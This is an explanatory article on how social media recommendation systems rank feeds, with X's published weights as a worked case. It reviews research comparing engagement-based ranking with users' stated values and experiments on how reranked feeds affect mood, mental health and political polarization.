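# Ranking feeds by viewers' values instead of engagement, and the risk of reinforcing existing preferences

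## How does a recommendation system choose what a viewer sees?

A recommendation system is software that selects and orders content separately for each person who uses a service. Recommendation systems assemble the feeds of social networks, choose the next clip in a short-video app and fill the home screens of music and film services. Unlike search engines, they offer content as soon as a person opens the app, without needing a query. Most order content mainly by predicted engagement, which is a model's estimate of how likely a viewer (anyone who reads or watches a feed) is to click, keep watching, like, reply or share.

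Critics of engagement-based ranking say that people often click on things that, on reflection, they do not care for. Several research groups have therefore built feeds that rank content by the viewer's values, such as caring or tradition. People react strongly to what they oppose, so engagement-based ranking often shows it to them, while a feed that follows their values may be calmer but also more one-sided. Both the criticism and the proposed remedy concern how the system scores each item, which is one step in a longer process.

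### Gathering candidates and predicting reactions

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual sequence. A fast, rough search first narrows up to billions of items to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates that might suit the viewer. A ranking model then scores each candidate, and the system selects those with the highest scores. Many systems finish by reranking, or reordering the selected items, for instance to vary the topics or sources. Working in stages saves time because the slower ranking model scores only the candidates found by the fast search. *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (Zou and Sun, 2025), which reviewed 228 industry papers whose methods companies had tested on live users, points out that a method that takes minutes to return a result is impractical however good its recommendations are.

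The social network X, formerly Twitter, publishes much of the code behind its "For You" feed. According to documentation X (2026) released in May, the system gathers recent posts from accounts the viewer follows and adds posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow. To find the latter, one neural network turns the viewer's characteristics and past engagement into a list of numbers, and another turns each post into a similar list. For each post, the system multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results (the "dot product"), then keeps the posts with the highest totals. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the viewer has already seen and posts from accounts the viewer has blocked or muted.

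Past behaviour thus shapes the feed before ranking begins. If the search for candidates misses a post, that post cannot appear, even if the ranking model would have scored it highly, so any later reordering is limited to the posts the search found.

Next, the system predicts how the viewer will respond to each candidate post. X uses a transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots, to estimate the probability of various actions from the viewer's engagement history. These include liking, replying, reposting, clicking, watching the video and following the author, as well as hostile actions such as marking the post "not interested", muting or blocking its author, and reporting it. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's analysis of the code that X released in August 2026, counts about sixty predictions per post.

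### Combining the predictions

A post with sixty predictions needs a single score before the system can sort it. X obtains one by multiplying each predicted probability by a weight and adding up the products:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

An invented example shows how much the ranking depends on the weights. Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of 15. Post A is a photo of a friend's garden, and the model predicts a 10% chance that the viewer will like it and a 1% chance that they will reply. Post B mocks a politician, and the model predicts a 3% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply.

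- Post A: 1 × 0.10 + 15 × 0.01 = 0.25
- Post B: 1 × 0.03 + 15 × 0.04 = 0.63

Post B ranks first, although the viewer is more than three times as likely to like post A. With these probabilities, B ranks first whenever a reply has more than about 2.3 times the weight of a like. Hostile actions, such as reporting a post, have negative weights and can reverse the order. If there is also a 0.2% chance that the viewer reports post B, and a report has a weight of −200, B's score falls by 0.40 to 0.23, just below A's.

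X added its working weights to its public code on 13 August 2026 (Antipov, 2026, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, "Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"). According to JOPR, that release gave a like a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20 and a report −234. Each weight multiplies the estimated chance that this particular viewer will take that action. The formula contains no count of what other people have already done, so the many people who divided 234 by 0.5 were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are very rare, so without a large weight their tiny probabilities would hardly affect the score.

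Companies revise these numbers often. When Twitter first published its code in 2023, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets or 54 likes, according to a file discussed in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. In August 2026, a reply counted as much as 10 likes. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread that tracks the releases, Mick recorded the weight of "not interested" moving from −43.2 in August to −55.72 by early December, when a like had a weight of 0.708. X had also begun to label posts that try to provoke replies. According to X's description of the label, predicted replies to such posts do not count in the ranking, though Mick could not confirm that X had switched this exclusion on.

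The system then adjusts the summed scores. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score in the August code, a third keeps 43.75%, and later ones keep less, down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the viewer does not follow keep 75%. The system can also move one little-seen post by a small account up to around fifteenth place, to give new material a chance to find an audience. A last step weighs each post's score against its similarity to other posts, so that near-identical posts do not fill the screen. X needs this separate step because its model scores each post without reference to the other candidates, and so cannot account for variety. The system selects 50 posts, removes those that fail checks for spam, violence and similar problems, and shows 35.

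### Why companies rank by engagement

Stray and colleagues define engagement as behaviour that arises in the ordinary use of a platform and that people assume correlates with value to the viewer, the company or someone else. By this definition, engagement is a proxy for something harder to observe. Companies rely on it largely because other data is scarce. A company can ask viewers directly whether a post was worth their time, as Facebook has done in surveys, but few viewers receive a survey and they will answer only so many questions. Paid raters can judge content, but they cost money and often disagree. Ordinary use of the service produces behavioural data from every viewer, in quantities many orders of magnitude larger.

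Engagement is also tied to a platform's income. Zou and Sun write that news and music platforms aim to get people to return and spend more time, because that time creates room for advertisements and makes memberships easier to sell. On a large service, they add, even a 1% improvement can bring in substantial money. But many scoring formulas also include other signals, such as a source's credibility, because engagement may not match what viewers or anyone else get out of the content.

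The signals and incentives vary by type of service. On a social feed, viewers can respond to a post in many ways, and much of the material comes from people they follow. Advertising usually funds the feed, so the company benefits from each extra minute viewers spend on it. Short-video apps such as TikTok also make most of their money from advertising, but they play one clip at a time, generally by strangers. The app can measure whether a viewer stays or swipes away, even if they never press a button, so it can learn about a new viewer quickly and relies less on whom they follow.

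A subscription service for films or music charges the same fee whether a subscriber uses it for two hours a month or sixty. The company needs subscribers to renew, and it treats the time they spend on the service as a sign that they will. The catalogue is mostly professional work and gives viewers little to reply to, so there is almost no equivalent of the reward that social media posts get for provoking arguments. Several film services now also sell cheaper tiers with advertising, which bring back the incentive to increase viewing time.

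### Preferences, interests and values

People arguing about feeds often confuse revealed preferences, stated preferences, interests and values. A revealed preference is what a person's behaviour suggests they want. A stated preference is what they say they want to see when asked. An interest is a taste for a subject or type of content, such as chess or cookery. A value is a broad principle that a person considers important, such as caring, tradition or achievement. Values are fairly stable and can last for life, while an interest can fade within a month.

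A viewer's revealed preference, measured by watch time, can differ from her stated preference, which is what she says she wants to see, even on the same evening. For example, a woman might watch every video about an illness because she is afraid she has it. Her watch time indicates that she wants more of these videos, but if asked that night, she would say she wanted to see anything else. A system that infers interests from behaviour will class her as interested in the illness, along with a medical student who watched the same videos out of curiosity, and their viewing records may not show any difference between them.

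Her values don't settle what the feed should show her either. She may care a lot about her safety and about her children, who need her to be well, and videos about symptoms relate to both. A feed that looked for content about personal safety could show her more of the videos that frighten her, or a doctor's calm account of how rare the disease is. Her stated preference could also mislead, if one of the videos she wants to avoid would have sent her to a doctor in time. The example is hard because each measure carries some information and none is the single correct one. Most feeds nonetheless rely mainly on behaviour, and Stray and colleagues list several reasons why it can fail to represent what people want, including cognitive biases, missing information, coercion and lowered expectations.

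Anyone who wants to rank by values needs a list of them. The one that recurs in this field comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory of basic human values researchers have tested in many countries. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, use its latest version, which has 19 values in four groups:

| Group | Values |
|---|---|
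| Openness to change | independent thought, independent action, stimulation, pleasure |
| Self-enhancement | achievement, power, wealth, reputation |
| Conservation | personal security, security of society, tradition, obedience to rules, avoiding upset to others, humility |
| Self-transcendence | caring, dependability, equality and justice for all, protection of nature, tolerance |

Schwartz arranged the values in a circle. Neighbouring values share a motive, so a person who prizes tradition will probably also prize obedience to rules. Values on opposite sides conflict, as achievement and caring do. Most people hold all 19 values to some degree but order them differently, and that order helps predict behaviour such as voting and cooperation with strangers. A ranking system that favours posts expressing one value will therefore tend to push down posts expressing the opposite value.

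### The values in a ranking that names none

X's formula is not neutral, even though it contains no term for tradition or caring. *Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms* (Bernstein, Christin and colleagues, 2023) argues, as later work does after it, that any ranking encodes a notion of what is good because it puts some content above other content. Designers decide which actions to predict and how much weight to give each one. In the invented example above, cutting the weight of a reply from 15 to 2 would put the garden post ahead of the jibe, even if what the viewer wants stayed the same.

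Companies apply the same preference when they decide whether to keep a change to the formula. They test the change on a sample of viewers and look mainly at measures such as how many people open the app each day and how often. If a change made viewers more tolerant of their neighbours but did not affect how often they opened the app, these measures would show no improvement. Bernstein and colleagues conclude that feeds mostly serve the individual viewer's sense of agency, enjoyment and stimulation, which belong with openness to change, one of the four groups of values in Schwartz's scheme.

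Their article is a commentary and does not measure how much of each value a feed contains. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They showed people their own X feed beside a version reranked for a single value and asked which expressed that value more. People chose the reranked feed 86.1% of the time on average for self-transcendence values, but only 67.6% for openness to change, where guessing would give 50%. X's ranking may already select for novelty and independence, so that reranking for them changes little, or people may find "independent action" harder to recognise in a post than caring. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

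Bernstein and colleagues themselves qualify even the claim that feeds serve enjoyment. They say a system tuned to individual reactions can go wrong, because content that offends people's values also attracts their attention.

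## Why do people engage with things they say they do not value?

A guest at a party may eat a whole bowl of potato chips and still hope that the host doesn't refill it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses this example to question how platforms learn from behaviour. A well-meaning host who refills the bowl because it is empty leaves the guest worse off, whereas refilling a bowl of salad would do no harm. In the paper's model, the platform is meant only to make people happy, but it can still fail because it assumes that people want what they consume.

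### An impulsive self and a reflective self

In the model, each viewer has an impulsive self and a reflective self. If the item on the screen appeals to the impulsive self, the viewer goes straight to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and it can predict how the impulsive self will behave once the app is open.

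Four quantities determine the outcome:

- p is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- v is the average value to the reflective self of an item it wants.
- W is the value of what the viewer could otherwise have done in the time one item takes.

On average the reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items. After that, further items are worth nothing to it, but the viewer keeps watching until an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. This adds p/(1 − p) items on average. Since every item costs W in lost time:

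net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

Suppose that a wanted video is worth 2 and the time it takes is worth 1. The table compares four invented feeds.

| Feed | p | q | Wanted videos | Unwanted videos | Total | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.8 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Harder to stop watching | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Worth watching for longer | 0.5 | 0.875 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
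| Hardest to stop watching | 0.9 | 0.8 | 5 | 9 | 14 | −4 |

A company that tested the second and third feeds against the original would see viewing rise from six videos to nine in both cases. It would probably keep either change, although one cuts the viewer's benefit from 4 to 1 and the other raises it to 7.

With the last feed, the reflective self will not open the app once p passes about 0.83, when a session averages ten videos, because it foresees a loss. As the company makes its feed harder to leave, viewing climbs steadily to that point and then drops to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to quitting "cold turkey" and remark that people who announce they are deleting an account are often the platform's heaviest users.

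An item can please both selves, so the model does not imply that a platform should remove everything that appeals to impulse. It implies that the effect of a feature such as autoplay depends on the content, since autoplay saves effort when the viewer wants the next video and otherwise wastes her time.

### Why recommending only worthwhile things fails

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, start from the same conflict and work out what a system should recommend. They give each item two properties, which can differ from viewer to viewer. Enrichment is whatever the viewer really wants to get from content, and temptation is the item's pull at the moment of choosing. The viewer picks the option with the highest choice score:

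choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

Here λ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the viewer gives to enrichment when choosing. The viewer scores alternatives to the service, such as sleeping, studying or opening another app, in the same way.

A viewer whose λ is 0.25 chooses what to watch by giving enrichment a weight of 0.25 and temptation a weight of 0.75. A classic epic with an enrichment of 9 and a temptation of 1 scores 3. Scrolling through another app, with an enrichment of 1 and a temptation of 5, scores 4. If the service recommends only the epic, she will scroll and gain 1 in enrichment. If it recommends a good thriller (6 and 4, for a score of 4.5), she will watch it and gain 6. But if it also recommends a trashy reality show (2 and 8, for a score of 6.5), she will choose that and gain only 2. An extra suggestion can therefore hurt the viewer in this model, whereas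 in most theories of recommendation it cannot, because she can ignore it.

One of the researchers ordered the epic *Lawrence of Arabia* from Netflix when the company still mailed DVDs, and returned it unwatched four months later. The researcher finally watched it on a 15-hour flight with few alternatives.

Anwar and colleagues derive the rule that a recommender should choose the item that will enrich the viewer most on average, given the chance that she rejects it and what she would do instead. Under this rule, someone who would otherwise gamble online should get a lively science programme, while a student putting off exam revision should get something dull enough that she goes back to revising.

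In simulations with 1,000 artificial users and 250 items, this rule did better than ranking by clicks, ratings, temptation or enrichment alone. When the alternatives outside the service were more tempting and less enriching, ranking by clicks also did better than ranking by enrichment, because it kept people from something worse. The researchers repeated the test with real film ratings from the site MovieLens, but they had to simulate which films people were offered and which they chose. So the results show that the rule works if people choose as the model assumes, but not whether they do. The researchers add that their model suits YouTube and Netflix better than X, where people take in a post almost as soon as it appears.

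### Is the reflective answer only self-flattery?

Both models give priority to the preferences of the reflective self. Kleinberg and colleagues present this as a choice, and treat those preferences as the person's "actual" ones. A sceptic could object that people answer questions about their viewing by describing the person they would like to be. A man who asks for documentaries and watches reality shows every night may just like reality shows. On this view, his viewing is better evidence of what he likes because it takes up his evenings, whereas he gives up nothing by asking for documentaries in a survey.

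*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, a 2023 paper, compares recommendations for what people actually wanted with recommendations for what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more, which gives some support to the view that their stated ideals are a pose. But afterwards they felt their time had been less well spent than with the second kind, and they were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. If their ideals were a pose, they would have little reason to think less of a service that ignored them. This does not settle the dispute, because people who say they would pay may not actually do so.

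The *Lawrence of Arabia* example also supports both explanations. Since the case stayed unopened for four months, the viewer's wish to see the film may have been self-flattery. But the flight suggests that the viewer did want to see it and had kept choosing easier entertainment.

### What X promoted in 2024

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) measured the gap on X in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 American users of X, with quotas to match the country's mix of ethnicity, gender and party. Participants reported how important each of Schwartz's 19 values was to them. They also installed a browser extension that recorded their "Following" feed, which holds posts from accounts they follow, and their "For You" feed, which X ranks for them. A language model labelled the values in each post.

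The researchers then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the For You feed, an effect they call amplification. The measure excludes posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow, so it shows how X selects among posts from accounts the viewer has already chosen.

The researchers correlated two rankings of the 19 values, one by importance to the participant and one by prominence in the posts. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings have the same order, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

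| Participants' values compared with | Everyone | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts by accounts they follow | 0.302 | no party difference | no party difference |
| Values X amplified | −0.150 | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Posts they liked | – | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts they reposted | – | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts they replied to | – | −0.070 | 0.056 |

People followed accounts that broadly shared their values, but X's selection from those accounts went slightly against their values, with a correlation of −0.15. When the researchers repeated the study, the correlation was −0.199 for Democrats and 0.037 for Republicans. Three of the researchers wrote in an article republished by Stuff that the amplified content was more than four times more misaligned for Democrats than for Republicans. That ratio means little because the Republican figure was so close to zero that it changed sign in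 the second study. Participants thought X's selection matched their values slightly, so they were not aware of most of the mismatch.

X boosted conservation values most, especially obedience to rules, security of society and tradition. It demoted caring, dependability and concern for all people. It also slightly favoured openness to change, which fits the finding by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues that engagement-ranked feeds are rich in individualistic values such as pleasure and novelty.

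These results suggest an explanation for part of the gap between the parties. The researchers appear to have compared every participant with a single set of amplification figures estimated for the whole sample. A feed that promoted tradition to everyone would suit Republicans better than Democrats, even if X had learned nothing about what each person likes to argue with.

### Replies as a source of the mismatch

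Epstein and colleagues propose a different explanation, starting from the last three rows of the table. People mostly liked and reposted content that matched their values. This also weakens the sceptic's case, because it shows that the questionnaire answers correspond to some of what people do. But Republicans replied to posts that only faintly matched their values, and Democrats to posts that slightly opposed them, which is what one would expect if people often reply to object.

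Replies were only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, but X gives them extra weight. The researchers cite code that Twitter published in 2023, in which a predicted reply counts up to 27 times as much as a predicted like (the file that NYU's center examined puts it at 54). At 27 times, if about seven of every 100 interactions were replies and the rest were likes, the replies would carry twice as much total weight as the likes (189 against 93). A Democrat who argues with posts about tradition would then receive more of them, argue with those too, and receive still more.

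The evidence for this loop is thin. The engagement data contains 961 interactions with labelled posts, from 149 people. If 6.8% of those interactions were replies, the finding is based on about 65 replies. The researchers recorded them in the 24 hours after collecting the feeds, so they cannot have shaped those feeds. The argument holds only if people had replied in the same way before. No one varied the weight of replies at random to test their effect. The 2023 weights were also more than a year old by the time of the study, and X changes its weights often.

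The paper says future work must test the mechanism causally. Epstein told 404 Media, in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), that X may simply carry more right-wing content, or that Democrats may be more inclined to engage with posts they disagree with. Popular accounts have been less careful. The article in Stuff calls the weight of replies "the smoking gun". Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, although the paper's data on likes and reposts suggest the opposite. There is more evidence for the broader claim that people's behaviour differs from their stated preferences. Milli and colleagues (2025) found in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* that users were less likely to prefer the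 political tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking selected for them.

After the paper came out in August 2026, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, posted that the site no longer favours replies as it once did. He said that the part of the system that predicts replies had been the largest source of "ragebait" (posts meant to provoke anger), and that the company knew angry replies caused people to see more of it. According to Bier, X multiplied the reply prediction by 15 for posts by friends in July, which cut ragebait by an "order of magnitude".

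This is an unusually direct admission from someone who ran the product, and it supports the idea that replies were bringing unwelcome posts into feeds. But Bier did not say how X measured ragebait, and replies still matter after the change. Mick reported that by December, a reply between two accounts that follow each other was worth 20 points, about 28 times as much as a like.

The change also would not necessarily remove the mismatch that Epstein and colleagues measured, because they studied posts from followed accounts, some of which belong to friends. X made another change in July that is easy to confuse with this one. Moon (2026) reported in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* that it moves a person's replies higher in the comments under their friends' posts. That change affects the order of comments, whereas Bier was describing how X chooses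 posts for the feed.

### How young adults describe the gap

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, asked 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 about their own experience of engaging with things they say they do not value. They first gave each person one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react as usual. Each person then divided ten coins among eight different posts of the same kinds, according to how much they wanted similar posts in an ideal news feed. Participants gave significantly more coins to reliable sources, but they did not engage with reliable sources any more than with unreliable ones.

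The researchers interviewed only people who showed a gap between what they engaged with and what they said they valued, so the interviews cannot be used to estimate how common the gap is. Of the 38 people who qualified for the gap test, 34 had one. However, the criterion was easily met. A person had a gap if they engaged with low-quality news and then gave that kind of content no more than one coin. With ten coins to spread over eight posts, many kinds of content would get one coin or none.

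In the interviews, people mostly blamed the platforms. One participant had liked a single conspiracy post and then received many similar posts they did not want. Another said, "The platform pushes popular stuff that isn't necessarily what I want." Participants suspected that companies make money from controversy, and that people with strong opinions react most and so have too much influence on what everyone sees. Those happiest with their feeds tended to feel in control of them. These explanations may be right about platforms, but they cannot explain why participants in the one-minute test, where the researchers had picked the posts, still engaged with sources they said they did not want. That result fits better with a conflict within the viewer, as in the model of the two selves.

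Kim and colleagues also tried to limit self-flattery by asking people to build a feed for an invented character (a liberal activist, an undecided free thinker or a young conservative) instead of describing their own ideal feed. Participants ranked posts from a pool of 15, then compared the result with the same pool ranked by total engagement. Their feeds resembled the engagement ranking less than random orderings did. Participants favoured accurate sources and a balance of views, and one deliberately put Fox News next to CNN. But overall, their feeds mixed left and right about as much as the engagement ranking did.

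This is encouraging for anyone who worries that stated preferences lead to one-sided feeds, but the researchers had included both sides in the pool. Using invented characters is also a problem, because asking what someone else's feed should contain reveals what a person thinks is good for people, which she might not want to read herself.

Four participants produced feeds much like the engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose, playing the role of a company that wants to hold people's attention. The other two wanted a trustworthy, educational feed but did not know which outlets were reliable, and ended up choosing posts that grabbed attention. They lacked information, and a stronger commitment to their values would not have helped.

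### Readers disagree about the values in a post

Any study that compares people's values with their feeds needs a person or program to decide which values each post expresses. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values?*, found that people often disagree about this. They had 1,079 Americans rate 30 posts each for Schwartz's 19 values, on a scale from 0 to 6, after a short training and a test. Most of the 5,211 posts had several raters. One post pointed out that not all disabilities are visible. Its raters all agreed that it expressed concern for all people and did not express tradition, but they disagreed about humility, since only some read the post as a reminder to be humble in judging others.

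Two people's ratings of the same post had an average correlation of only 0.20. This measure is strict: if two readers each see a single, different value in a post, their correlation is slightly negative even though they agree that the other 17 values are absent. The figure is therefore more useful for comparing raters than for judging how well people agree overall. Ratings by GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, had a lower correlation with people's ratings, at 0.165. After the researchers trained it further on posts that readers mostly agreed about, the correlation rose to 0.294. It reached 0.334 when they adjusted the predictions for each person, using that person's answers to 25 calibration questions.

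People may disagree about which values a post expresses partly because they project their own values onto it. For eight of the 19 values, including achievement and security of society, how much a person held the value helped predict whether they would see it in a post.

The study of X used this labelling method, including the personal adjustment. Random disagreement would mostly push its correlations towards zero, and would not by itself make a positive correlation negative. Projection could distort the results more, because if a woman who prizes achievement sees it everywhere and the labels follow her reading, the accounts she follows will seem to fit her values better than another reader would judge. This could explain some of the 0.302 correlation between people's values and those of the accounts they follow.

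Raters disagreed most about the labels for humility, caring and dependability. For caring, a typical rater was 1.6 points from the other raters' average, compared with 0.4 for personal security. Caring and dependability are also among the values that X demoted, so that result depends on some of the least certain labels. A feed that promoted caring would have the same problem, because two viewers who value caring equally could still disagree about which posts should rank highest.

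## Does ranking for engagement make viewers worse off, and what does changing it cost?

People may be no worse off for engaging with posts they say they do not value. To find out whether a feed does harm, researchers have to change it for some people, leave it unchanged for others, and compare how the two groups fare.

The results are easier to understand if we separate three outcomes: mood in the moment, mental health over weeks, and attitudes to political opponents, because a change to the feed can affect one without affecting the others. In one experiment, a calmer feed seems to have made people more anxious and depressed.

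### Four experiments on real feeds

Platforms rarely let outsiders alter their ranking, so most researchers use a browser extension, a small program that participants install on their computers. The extension intercepts posts before they appear on screen and can reorder them, remove some or add others. The control group installs the same extension but usually sees the platform's own feed.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) reports a ten-day study of 1,256 Democrats and Republicans on X in the summer of 2024. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, support for political violence and opposition to working with the other party. It flagged posts that expressed at least four of them, which made up about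 a tenth of what participants saw. After three days without changes, a browser extension moved flagged posts far down the feed for some participants, who saw 91% fewer of them than their control group. In a parallel experiment, the extension added flagged posts from other participants' feeds.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge was larger and ran for six months, from September 2024 to February 2025. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, chose three rankings through a competition among researchers and added two of their own. They tested the five on 9,386 American users of Facebook, X and Reddit, including a control group of 2,729:

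- Uprank Bridging raised posts and comments that a program scored as compassionate, curious, respectful or well reasoned.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic did the same and also lowered insults, threats and moral outrage.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of the feed, mainly with posts that go against type, such as a report that Texas produces more solar energy than California.
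- Diverse Approval replaced political posts with others that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to find valuable.
- Add News inserted stories from 95 reliable outlets across the political spectrum, up to 15% of the feed.

Bluesky, a social network similar to X, lets anyone build a feed, so researchers can test feeds there without an extension. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed was chronological, and another ranked posts by predicted engagement. The third, called "diversified extremity", reduced the influence of the few extreme accounts that post the most.

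Descriptions of that third feed differ. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, it also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports that it only showed less from the loudest accounts, regardless of content. The paper's supplement lists toxicity and constructive dialogue among the features the team measured for each post, which fits the university's description better. If that description is right, the feed showed fewer toxic posts partly because the researchers designed it to.

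In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) used an extension that hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks instead of reordering them. They counted a post as toxic if a program predicted that at least a third of readers would find it rude, disrespectful or likely to drive someone out of a conversation. The extension reduced toxic content from 7.75% of what people saw to 0.05%. The analysis covers 664 people, who took part either during the 2024 campaign or in the summer of 2025. For half of the control group, the extension hid posts at random, to check whether losing posts bothers people regardless of toxicity.

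These feeds followed the researchers' ideas of what is good for people or for democracy, not the viewers' own values. Only Brady and colleagues built an engagement-ranked feed and compared it with alternatives. The other teams started from the platforms' own rankings, which mix engagement with other signals, so their studies mainly show the effect of showing people more or less of a certain kind of post.

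### Mood while scrolling

Piccardi and colleagues used short surveys in the feed to ask people how angry or sad they felt, on a scale from 0 to 100. Anger fell by about 5 points and sadness by nearly 4 when the feed showed fewer hostile posts, and both rose by similar amounts when it showed more. Calm and excitement did not change in either experiment.

After the study ended, participants reported how often they felt each emotion while reading social media over the past week. The groups no longer differed significantly. The researchers conclude that the effects were probably short-lived. But the later question was cruder, since it offered only five answers, from "never" to "all the time", and relied on people's memory of a whole week.

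Stray and colleagues also asked about anger, sadness and disgust inside the feed, and found no effect. But they received only 2,297 answers, and the margin of error was about half a point either way on a five-point scale. They could not have detected a change in anger like the one on X, which would be about 0.2 points on that scale.

After the election, Bluesky users with the diversified extremity feed reported enjoying the platform more than users with the engagement-ranked feed did. Enjoyment was an exploratory outcome, measured with questions such as whether people looked forward to using Bluesky, so it reflects satisfaction with the service more than mood.

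### Mental health over weeks

The benefits do not seem to extend to mental health. Stray and colleagues asked five standard questions about whether people had recently felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in their daily lives. Taken together, the five rankings changed the score by −0.003 standard deviations (a unit based on how much people differ from one another), with a margin of error of about 0.04 either way. Any average effect is therefore probably very small, at least from changing these feeds on a computer.

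Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that after six weeks with the toxicity filter, people's symptoms of anxiety and depression had risen by 0.15 SD relative to the control group. Anxiety rose by 0.7 points on a 21-point scale and depression by 1.0 on a 27-point scale. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms of either rose by 12 percentage points; 31% of the sample had such symptoms at the start.

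Several checks suggest that the effect is real. Hiding posts at random did not make symptoms worse, so seeing fewer posts does not by itself explain the result. The effect was similar during the election campaign and outside it. It was still 0.13 SD at twelve weeks, although this estimate is less precise because more people had dropped out. People with the filter were no more likely than others to report a change in their social media experience, so they were probably not reacting to knowing that their feeds had been altered.

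But the effect is surprisingly large. The researchers cite two earlier experiments in which giving up Facebook altogether improved wellbeing by 0.09 SD and about 0.06 SD. It would be odd if hiding about 8% of the posts people saw on their computers reduced wellbeing by more than giving up Facebook improved it. The analysis also covers fewer than half of the 1,394 people who enrolled, though dropout did not differ between the groups.

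The Prosocial Ranking Challenge gives another reason for doubt. In its larger sample, a ranking that demoted toxic posts had no detectable effect on wellbeing (0.003 SD, with a margin of error of about 0.05). Both results could be right if demoting a post affects people less than deleting it does, or if anxiety symptoms are more sensitive to the feed than general cheerfulness is. The experiments differ in both respects, so comparing them cannot show which explanation is correct.

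### Why removing hostility might increase loneliness

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues argue that people use social media partly for company, and that even a hostile post shows them that others are present. Suppose a man's brother-in-law posts an insulting rant about the school board. The man learns from it what his relative is worked up about and what people in town are arguing over. If a filter hides the post, he avoids the insults but also hears less from his family.

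Loneliness rose by 0.34 SD, the largest change among the possible explanations the researchers measured. This estimate is based on about 170 people, because the researchers added the questions after many participants had finished the six weeks. When they included those participants' answers from the twelve-week survey, the estimate fell to 0.21 SD.

Differences between groups of participants also fit the explanation. Symptoms rose more among people whose feeds contained many posts from acquaintances rather than public figures and organisations. They rose among people who mainly used Facebook or X, but hardly at all among people who mainly used Reddit, which organises posts by topic. They also rose among Democrats and Republicans, but barely among independents.

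The difference between partisans and independents may depend on which side's toxic posts the filter removed. On Facebook, 48% of the toxic political posts favoured the viewer's own party, usually by attacking the other one, and 11% favoured the opposing party. On X, the figures were 44% and 15%. The remaining posts were ambiguous. Engagement-based ranking often shows people what they oppose, but much of the hostility in these feeds favoured the viewer's side. A viewer may dislike the tone of such a post and still be glad that someone is arguing for her side.

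The researchers also considered whether people feel better about themselves when they see others behave badly. Participants with the filter rated their own qualities less favourably relative to other people's, but this result was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of outcomes tested. The comparisons between groups are also only suggestive, because people were not randomly assigned their friends or party. The researchers recommend trying warning labels instead of hiding posts, and moderating posts from friends more lightly than posts from influencers and institutions.

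### Attitudes to opponents

Showing people fewer hostile posts more consistently improves how they feel about the other political side. Researchers usually measure this with a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). On X, participants who saw fewer hostile posts became 2.1 points warmer toward the opposing party, and those who saw more became 2.5 points colder. Piccardi and colleagues say each change is comparable in size to at least three years of the long-term trend in American attitudes. The improvement could be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 points, so the study gives good evidence that feelings improved but little evidence of how much.

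The Prosocial Ranking Challenge reduced an index of affective polarization, or dislike of people on the other political side, by 0.027 standard deviations. The average gap between how warmly people rated their own side and the other side was about 40 points, and it shrank by 1.5 points. That change was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the change in the full index met it. Participants felt slightly warmer toward the other side and slightly cooler toward their own.

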